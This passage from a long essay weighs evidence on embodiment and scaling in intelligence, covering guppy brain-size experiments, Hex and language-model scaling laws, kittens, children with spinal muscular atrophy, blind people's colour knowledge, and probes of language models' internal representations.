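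The objection that machines learn from other people's bodies also does not apply to every machine. AlphaZero was given only the rules of its games, and its strategies were new enough to change how people play chess and Go. But those rules completely describe its world. AlphaProof used more human knowledge, since it started from human proofs. A stronger test would be a system that learned a broad range of abilities with no human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Silver's company, says the company is attempting this by training agents through trial and error in an environment, without first training them on anything people have written. If the agents reached human-level intelligence in a purely digital environment, the objection would not apply to them, although people would still have designed the environment. If they reached it only after controlling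 simulated bodies in a simulated physical world, that would show that a physical body is unnecessary, but embodiment theorists could still argue that a simulated one had made the difference.

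## Experiments that add processing and leave the body unchanged

Biologists and computer scientists have come close to measuring how much extra processing achieves when little else changes, a question neither set of arguments settles. They have bred fish with larger brains, trained many versions of one game program, and enlarged language models step by step. The learner's senses and ways of acting stay almost the same in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about processing than a comparison of a cockroach with a search engine.

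### Guppies bred for larger brains

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they bred some guppies, small tropical fish that reproduce quickly, for large brains and others for small ones, relative to body size. Weighing a brain kills the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest. They repeated this in three separate populations so that a chance difference in one could not explain the result. After two generations, the large brains were about 9 per cent larger than the small ones.

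The team then tested whether the fish could learn to tell two from four. They put a card with two symbols on one side of each tank and a card with four on the other, and placed food only beside the number the fish was meant to learn. Later they showed the cards without food and recorded which one the fish swam to first. In training, each of the four symbols was half the size of each of the two, so both cards had the same total area of symbols. In the test, all the symbols were the same size, so a fish that had only learned to look for small symbols could not have used size to choose a card.

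Large-brained female guppies did better on the number task than small-brained ones. If brain size made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about six times in a thousand. Large-brained males had no such advantage, but male guppies are hard to motivate with food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, instead offered males a female at the end of a maze, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. The males' result on the number task may therefore reflect a lack of interest in food more than a limit on what they can learn. The maze did not test numerical ability, though, and nobody has shown that a larger brain helps male guppies with numbers.

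The guppies with larger brains had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and the females had about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. The body therefore changed slightly, although the fish kept the same kinds of eyes, fins and mouths. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped develop the idea that animals compensate for large brains with smaller guts. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar work on mammals such as mice.

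Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the experiment showed better learning. Their objections, as Kotrschal and colleagues describe them in their reply, are mostly about appetite and attention. Small-brained fish might have fed less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the cards with food. Large brains use a lot of energy, so large-brained fish might have been hungrier. They might also have preferred four symbols from the start, or noticed the cards more because the visual part of their brains was also larger.

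Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food and all of them ate every day. When the team offered 24 females an unfamiliar food for a week, the large-brained fish were no more eager to eat it than the small-brained ones. Untrained fish from the same populations showed no difference in preference for one card over the other. These answers rule out the idea that small-brained fish missed the training altogether. The evidence on hunger is weaker, because a test of 24 fish could easily miss a moderate difference in appetite.

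A later experiment gives a better idea of what the larger brain adds. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, tested 96 females from the seventh generation. Two generations earlier, the lines had differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons. Each fish had to push aside a disc to reach a brine shrimp. For half the fish, the red disc moved and the yellow one was stuck, and for the other half the reverse was true. After 30 trials the experimenters swapped the colours, and they did this ten times.

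An animal that realises the colours will keep swapping can switch after a single mistake. Some species make fewer errors with each swap, but both large- and small-brained guppies made more. At the end of the last round, the large-brained fish chose correctly 68 per cent of the time and the small-brained fish 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Within each round, though, the large-brained fish learned the new colour faster. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a swap, apparently because they remembered the old colour better after a two-day break. Boussard and colleagues conclude that brain size within a species mostly affects how well an animal learns, and does not give it a new way of learning. They acknowledge that the difference in brain size between their fish may have been too small to produce such a change.

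### Larger differences between species

Brain size varies far more between species than between lines of guppies, but so do nearly all other traits. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food in one place, watches the experimenter move it to another, and fails if it searches in the old place.

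Absolute brain volume predicted success best, ahead of brain size relative to the body. But 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table compares their scores with some of the earlier ones.

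| Species | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Correct on the cylinder task |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |

A jackdaw outperformed a gorilla despite having a brain about a ninetieth of the size. The results for guppies are just as hard to explain with the theory. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that they did about as well as most of MacLean's mammals and birds on an adapted version of the task, and that only monkeys and apes clearly outperformed them.

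Part of the explanation may be that volume is a poor measure of processing. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) shows that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A larger share of the birds' neurons is also in the forebrain, which *Bird brains* connects with flight, since a flying animal benefits from a light brain with small, tightly packed neurons. But a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times the size of a raven's, so if ravens have the doubled density typical of songbirds, they still have only about a thirteenth as many neurons as a chimpanzee.

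The task also has a ceiling, so a raven and a chimpanzee that both score 100 per cent may differ greatly on a harder one. Experience affects the scores too. All of Kabadayi's birds had encountered transparent surfaces before. In the earlier study, four of the seven bird species improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning what a transparent wall is.

The two tasks may not measure the same ability. Michael Beran, in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, denied that MacLean's results reveal how self-control evolved, and Kabadayi and colleagues agree with him that self-control involves giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed several data sets and found that supposed tests of inhibition often did not correlate. They regard the cylinder task as a test of understanding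 physical causes. On A-not-B, only monkeys and apes did better than chance. Yet *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, cites an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did about as well as primates on that task once they had learned to follow food moved by a human hand.

The animals in these comparisons differ in body and way of life as well as in brain. A chimpanzee reaches into the tube with its hand and a raven with its beak. Crows spend much of their time prising food out of things, so the task resembles what they already do. Among dogs, larger-brained breeds tend to show better inhibition, but they usually have larger bodies too.

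Brain volume did predict scores among the ten bird species when Kabadayi and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones. This suggests that a larger brain helps among animals with similar brains, but that differences in brain structure can outweigh size when the animals are less alike. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, while larger rodent brains gain fewer neurons for their extra mass than larger primate brains do. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) suggests that primate brains, like some neural network designs, have a plan that scales unusually well.

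### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another removes the differences between species. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of Associations between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences*, combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. A correlation of 0 would mean that brain volume gave no help in predicting a score, and 1 would mean that it predicted the score perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with brain volume:

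0.24² ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent

On an IQ test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone whose brain is larger than about 84 per cent of other people's would be expected to score 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15), and many people with smaller brains would score higher than that person.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) reports a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and cognitive test scores in 13,608 British adults, after controlling for age, sex, height and social background. The link is therefore unlikely to be only a by-product of being tall or well off, but this does not prove that extra volume causes higher scores, since a healthy childhood could increase both. Human brains also vary too little in size for a weak correlation among people to show what a brain ten times larger would do.

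### Hex

Computers allow a cleaner experiment because a programmer can change the amount of computation without changing the method. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their own two sides. Jones used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On any given board, every network received the same kind of input and could make the same moves, which is the closest a game-playing program comes to keeping the same body.

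Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and played them against each other in some 700 million matches. He used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, as in chess. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Ten times as much training computation raised the rating by about 500 points, enough for a 95 per cent chance of beating the weaker version. Doubling the computation was enough to win about two games in three.

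Jones points out that a much simpler contest has the same odds, one in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. More computation in Hex might similarly let a program pick the best of more strategies, but Jones treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone looks for them in other games.

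A program can also use computation during play, by examining possible continuations before each move. Jones varied this search from 1 position to 512. He found that with ten times as much computation in training, the program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much during play, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised him, because he had thought that a given improvement took much less computation during play than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

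These gains end at perfect play, where no better move exists and extra computation cannot improve the result. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones's best networks matched it. On the 9 × 9 board, this took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 takes 7⁶, or almost 118,000, times as much.

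The improvement was smooth, and results on small boards predicted results on large ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar curves that Neumann and Gros found for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones's experiment comes closer than any other here to scaling in the strict sense, but it produced only mastery of one game. A network that plays Hex perfectly cannot play Connect Four, and a million more games of Hex against itself would not help, because none of them would contain anything about Connect Four.

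### A scaling law for language models

Language models improve with computation in a similarly regular way, on a much broader task. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

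- *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in its training text.
- 1.69 is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.

The formula that Gwern used for GPT-3 had no such floor. Hoffmann and colleagues tested theirs by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

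*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The error is on a logarithmic scale. An error of 1.94 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about seven (*e*^1.94) equally likely tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take about a hundred times as much computation. Its error would be 1.81, equivalent to a choice among about six tokens.

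The formula also implies that adding parameters without adding training text can lower the error only so far. If Chinchilla had infinitely many parameters but the same text, the middle term would vanish and the error would still be 1.85. Gopher, an older DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher an error of 1.99, which is higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did outperform it.

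Long extrapolations depend on the curve's exact numbers, which are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the curve and put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their figures leave much less room for improvement.

### Error on text and ability at other tasks

A scaling law of this kind predicts only error on text. Patel's essay is a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic notes that language models already predict the next token better than people do. If that measured general ability, the models would have overtaken people years ago. The believer answers that scores on many tests also rise as models grow, and that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

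Both points have some support, but later work suggests that OpenAI's success does not extend to every task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict how well larger models would do on particular tasks. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely. A developer can therefore predict fairly accurately how much a larger model's error on text will fall, but still not know whether the model will get better at a task such as finding a mistake in a contract.

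### Running out of text

Developers also need more text to keep enlarging models efficiently. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that about 300 trillion tokens of usable text are public, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock. Training a model eight times as large on the whole stock would take about 70 times as much computation. Enlarging models further by the same formula would require more usable public text than exists.

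Patel's sceptic thought the data shortage was far worse. He assumed that training a model to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations, and calculated that this would require 100,000 times more data than seemed available. His estimate depended on the model gaining that ability by predicting more text, with much the same method. He also objected that nobody had shown trial-and-error training could increase a language model's underlying abilities, while the believer expected such training to start working once models got some answers right by themselves. The believer was closer to the truth, since developers now train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the models have improved greatly at both.

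Some of this newer training also follows scaling laws, but with a different shape. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to train language models by trial and error. With an unchanged method, performance rose with computation along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off, and they could predict the later part of a long run from its beginning. Some changes to the method raised the plateau, while others only made a model approach it faster.

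Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that further repetition soon lost its value. Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, asked how low the error could go with a small, fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. By limiting memorisation and combining the predictions of several models, they matched what the usual method would achieve with about five times as much text. This substituted computation for data, but it also required changes to the training method, so the gain did not come from scaling alone.

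### New abilities from the same training

Extra processing made the guppies and the Hex programs better at what the body and the task already let them learn. The guppies learned colours faster but did not learn to expect the next swap, and the Hex networks improved only at Hex. GPT-3 looks like a counterexample because it can pick up new tasks from a few examples, although it was trained only to predict text. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes this ability as learning to learn, which is close to what the guppies failed to do.

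Learning from examples helped GPT-3 with its training task, which was predicting text. Web pages contain many lists, translations and worked sums in which the first few items show how the rest will go, so a model that picks up the pattern predicts them better. The same was true of GPT-2's training task, but the smaller network was worse at picking up these patterns. Extra processing can therefore produce an ability that looks new, as long as that ability helps with the training task.

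The same essay gives an example in which task variety mattered. Programs that trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others. Programs that trained on thousands of levels began to handle levels they had never seen. A larger network trained on only a few hundred levels might have just memorised them better.

Predicting text is a far more varied task than playing Hex, since people write about nearly everything they do. Language models may be able to learn much more from it than they have so far, but these experiments do not show whether they could learn enough to reach human-level intelligence. Jones could tell when his networks had reached the ceiling because MoHex already played perfectly, but nobody has a perfect predictor of text to compare with a language model.

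## People and animals with limited movement or senses

Researchers can also keep the brain as it is and reduce what the body supplies. They have done this deliberately with animals, but with people they rely on diseases and differences that leave a child without movement, arms or sight from birth or soon afterwards, before the child has learned much through them. These cases test the developmental claim, that a learner needs a body while it learns, better than paralysis in adulthood does, because paralysed adults have already learned through moving.

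### The kitten carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein described the best-known of these experiments in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in the dark for their first 8 to 12 weeks. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other sat in a gondola at the far end of the bar, which moved the gondola to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes, but only the first could change its view by walking.

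After roughly 30 hours of this in a typical pair, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and blinked when an object came at them. The carried kittens did neither. In the visual cliff test, a kitten steps down onto glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The walking kittens always chose the shallow side, while the carried kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The carried kittens' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind. After 48 hours of moving about freely in a lit room, they passed both the paw and cliff tests.

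*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up that tested whether riding in the gondola had simply taught the kittens not to react to what they saw. Each kitten walked with one eye uncovered and rode with only the other uncovered. It later passed the tests when it used the eye it had walked with and failed them when it used the eye it had ridden with. A generally timid or inattentive kitten would have failed with both.

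The missing skills were also very specific. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (2022) describes kittens that wore a collar hiding their paws. These kittens, which had seen the results of walking but not of reaching, still stretched out their legs towards an approaching surface but could not guide a paw to a particular spot.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the carousel result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the carried kittens had been bored. They gave some stationary kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups later avoided the deep side of the cliff, although neither had walked in the light. Other kittens received as much light but had nothing interesting to look at, and they did not avoid the deep side. Walk's team concluded that attention mattered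 more than walking.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they could learn how the view changes with movement. They also mention that the carried kittens in the original experiment may have seen depth perfectly well but not yet learned which leg movements went with what they saw. The quick recovery fits this interpretation, because two days is a short time to learn to see but may be long enough to connect sight with leg movements.

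A newer version of the experiment used mice on trackballs in front of screens. One mouse's steps controlled both screens and both balls, and the second mouse's visual cortex did not develop normally. But the second mouse could try to walk one way while its ball and screen moved another, so it had misleading feedback as well as no control. Neither version can separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of poor sensory input.

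Held also studied adults who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Several later teams found no such difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers in the 1970s largely agreed that active movement helps people adapt but is not essential.

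### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 1, the severe infant form, become weak within six months of birth and, without treatment, never sit unaided. Children with type 2 can sit but not walk, and those with type 3 learn to walk. If handling things and moving around were necessary for intelligence, children with type 1 should show severe intellectual impairment.

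In the largest early study, from 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues compared 96 patients with spinal muscular atrophy, aged 6 to 18, with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, and the adolescents among them scored above the healthy groups. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) identifies a weakness in this evidence. Only 18 of the patients had type 1, and some of those were borderline cases of type 2. Of the 261 people von Gontard's team had hoped to study, 128 had died, most of them with type 1.

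James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested whether children who have never walked can keep track of places. They hid a toy in one of three cups in a row and turned the tabletop half a circle, so that a toy on the left ended up on the right. Twelve two-year-olds with spinal muscular atrophy type 2 did as well as healthy children at finding it. In a harder task, the experimenter moved the toy out of sight among three cloths, and 14 children with type 2 did better than 14 healthy ones, perhaps because the effort of reaching discouraged hasty guesses. In a third study, 12 children with type 2 understood French words such as "under" and "behind" as well as healthy children did, and were better at using the terms for "in front of" and "behind". Groups this small could miss a moderate impairment, but the results are evidence that a child can learn about space without walking. They don't show that a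 child can do so without handling objects, because children with type 2 can sit up and use their hands.

*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports on 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11. None could sit unsupported, and some could not speak. The children took Raven's matrices, a test in which one picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary with an eyebrow or eye movement. The median IQ was 120, and the lowest was 100, the average for all children. The 13 who also completed a grammar test understood sentences about as well as other children their age. Children with weaker muscles had much poorer speech but no lower IQ.

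These children were not a random sample of the 74 patients with type 1 seen at the clinic, because the team included only those who were medically stable and could reliably signal yes and no. The signal requirement would exclude a child whose intelligence was too impaired to learn one. The study also had no comparison group, and Raven's matrices measure only one kind of reasoning. But it shows that some children who have never sat up or walked reason as well as or better than most others.

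Other studies of type 1 have found impairment. In a 2017 study described by Polido and colleagues, 12 children with type 1 and 12 healthy children used an eye-tracking device to match pairs by looking at them for two seconds. The groups did equally well at matching identical pictures, but the children with type 1 were slower and less accurate at matching objects to colours, capital letters to small ones, and numerals to number words. Some may not have been used to the device, and any who had missed school would find letters and numerals harder for that reason alone.

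*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a girl and a boy with IQs of 40 or below, neither of whom could count. It also cites a German study in which 11 of 20 treated children with type 1 had cognitive deficits.

Drugs introduced since 2016 keep many more children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 alive and allow them to move more. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Fourteen scored below 85 for cognition, compared with about five expected in a typical group of that size. Children who used their hands more skilfully had higher cognitive scores (correlation 0.65). Overall strength and movement showed no clear link with cognition.

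This is the best evidence from the disease that handling objects helps a child's mind develop. But the causation could run the other way, since a more curious child may practise more with its hands. Some of the cognitive tasks also required reaching. The disease might also impair both movement and thinking, since type 1 may affect a child's brain as well as the muscles. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (2026) notes that the missing protein is active throughout the body, and that animals with too little of it grow fewer new cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

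Early treatment does not show which of these explanations is right, because it protects both movement and the supply of the protein. In *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* (2023), 4 of 11 children treated after symptoms began had low average or abnormal cognitive scores, compared with 1 of 7 treated before symptoms began. The groups are too small for this difference to be reliable, and either explanation could account for it.

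Among 31 adults with spinal muscular atrophy types 2 and 3, those with weaker bodies were better at planning and controlling their attention (*Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function*, 2021). One explanation is that people who cannot rely on their muscles put more effort into intellectual skills. If so, losing movement may change what a person practises without reducing how much they can learn.

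### People born without arms

Some psychologists think people recognise an action partly by covertly imitating it. On this view, seeing someone pour tea sets off a faint version of the same movement in the viewer's motor system. A person born without arms has never poured tea by hand and has no arm movements to imitate with.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this idea in eight experiments. People born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as well as other people did, though with some variation between individuals. They also made an error that researchers had taken as a sign that viewers covertly imitate the movements they see. Like other viewers, they tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, unless that position would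 be awkward for a real arm.

The same pattern had already appeared in a test where people see a hand at various angles and judge whether it is a left or a right hand. Most people take longer when their own hand would be hard to twist into the position shown. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) reports that a man born without arms was as fast and accurate as other people, and that awkward positions slowed him down too. He had presumably learned what arms can do by watching other people use theirs.

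*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that two people whose faces had never been able to move recognised other people's expressions normally. They may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate, so their success does not prove that most people recognise expressions the way they do.

In a later study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), Vannuscorps and Caramazza again found that people born without arms recognised ordinary mimed actions normally. But when the participants saw only a few moving points of light instead of a whole body, they were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Experience of moving an arm therefore seems to help people recognise arm actions when they can see little detail. The result fits better with the claim that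 having a body helps with some learning than with the claim that understanding actions requires one.

### What blind people know about colour and animals

Colour is a good test of what people can learn without sight, because nobody can feel, hear or smell it. Someone blind from birth who knows that strawberries are red must have learned it from what other people say.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University found that blind people understand a good deal about colour. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less likely to expect this of two cars. Both gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour has a purpose. Both also reasoned this way about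 invented objects, so the blind people were not just repeating facts they had heard.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour. The disagreement about colour was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words, and blind people might be expected to learn how animals look mainly from descriptions. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, knowing that a bat is a mammal that flies suggests that it has fur and is shaped roughly like a bird.

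Such inferences can miss details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) recounts that blind and sighted people both thought elephants and rhinos were larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people thought bears were larger than cows. An earlier study found that most blind people could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups, so colour mattered less to how they thought about these foods.

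Other studies also find the largest differences for animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind people mentioned fewer perceptible features of animals than sighted people did, and mimed animals less often. They mimed objects that people handle, such as bananas, just as often. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people disagreed most about which birds resemble each other. Even so, the blind people's brains responded differently to words for living things and words for places, so that distinction evidently does not depend on sight.

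Yanchao Bi's group studied where the brain stores knowledge of colour. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), they compared brain activity for fruits and vegetables of similar and different colours. In sighted people, similarities in colour showed up both in visual areas that respond to colour and in part of the temporal lobe connected with language. In people blind from birth, they showed up only in the temporal lobe. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* counts such comparisons among the few that can test whether a concept depends on the senses.

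Language seems to matter for knowledge of colour even in people who can see. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) reports that, in 33 people who had had strokes, damage to the fibres joining the language region to the visual cortex was associated with weaker knowledge of objects' colours, and that poor vision could not explain this. But Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found that the visual areas of monkeys, which have no human language, also register the usual colour of a familiar fruit when the picture is grey. Either sight or language alone can therefore be enough to learn that a strawberry is red.

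Blind people and language models both learn about colour without seeing it, and neither know what red looks like. This hardly matters for most purposes, such as picking a ripe strawberry from a written description, but it would matter to someone mixing paint.

### What the losses leave in place

The carousel and human results are compatible because they concern different abilities. Early in life, the carried kittens lacked a few ways of using sight to guide movement, but they gained them within two days of moving freely. The experiment did not test their reasoning. The children with spinal muscular atrophy took tests of reasoning, grammar and spatial search, but could not be tested on placing their feet correctly at the edge of a drop. Together, the results fit the claim that a body matters for physical skills. The kitten experiment was better controlled, since each pair saw nearly the same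 scene, but it provides less evidence about intelligence.

The human cases are strong evidence that intelligence does not require sight, arms or the ability to walk. Deaf people who grow up with sign language show that it does not require hearing either. It is harder to rule out a need for touch and signals from inside the body, because everyone in these studies had them. Polido and colleagues note that spinal muscular atrophy leaves sensation intact, so a child who cannot lift a spoon can still feel it, and can also feel hunger and her mother's touch.

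The children also chose where to look, and 15 of the 22 whom Zappa and colleagues studied drove powered wheelchairs, so the children were not passive in the way the carried kittens were. A child who gets a toy by signaling to a parent with her eyebrows has also acted on the world, though she relies on the parent to fetch it. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary software agent relied on a human helper in much the same way.

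These people also began with a human brain, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years in ancestors that moved and sensed. A human brain can develop normally with little movement, but this does not show that a newly built network without that evolutionary history could, even if it received the same sights and sounds.

Even taken together, these cases give no reason to doubt Chalmers's view that a person born with no working senses would probably never learn to think. People who lack one source of experience can rely on the others, and on carers who describe what they cannot perceive. Helen Keller, for example, learned language through touch.

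These cases do undermine any definition of intelligence that includes a list of physical feats, as Spiegel's does. A child with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy and an IQ of 120 cannot repair a car or untie a knot, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

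## What language models learn about the physical world from text

People born blind know a good deal about colour because other people talk about it. A language model trained only on text has no senses at all, so everything it has learned about rivers, oranges or slipping ladders came from what people wrote. Researchers can test how much it has learned by asking it questions, but a right answer may only repeat a sentence from its training text, so they have also looked inside the models.

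### How a probe works

Their main tool is the probe, a small and simple program that they train to read a fact from the activity inside a larger network. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world in Meta's Llama-2 models:

1. They gave the model nothing but a place name, such as "Caspian Sea".
2. They recorded the network's activity at the end of the name. In the largest model, this is a list of 8,192 numbers.
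3. Using thousands of places whose locations they knew, they fitted a weight to each number, so that the weighted numbers added up to the latitude as nearly as possible. They did the same for longitude.
4. They applied the same weights to places that had played no part in the fitting, and compared the results with the true locations.

The probe for latitude is a single sum, in which each *a* is one number from the model's activity, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant:

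latitude = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₈₁₉₂*a*₈₁₉₂

If this sum locates unfamiliar places well, the activity must contain information about where they are.

A probe may recover information that the model doesn't use. The temperature of an exhaust pipe can show how hard an engine is working, but the engine doesn't use that temperature to run. The probe may also supply some of the information itself. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that represents only which country a place is in. A probe could learn coordinates for each country and put every French town in the middle of France, so the coordinates would come from the probe. The best check is to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes to match.

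### A board that nobody described

The classic example of both steps comes from Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares in which players trap lines of the opponent's discs to change their colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model received each square's name as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4.

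After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games does not alone explain this, because when the team trained a new model without any games that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Probes that used a weighted sum misclassified at least a fifth of the squares. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained model.

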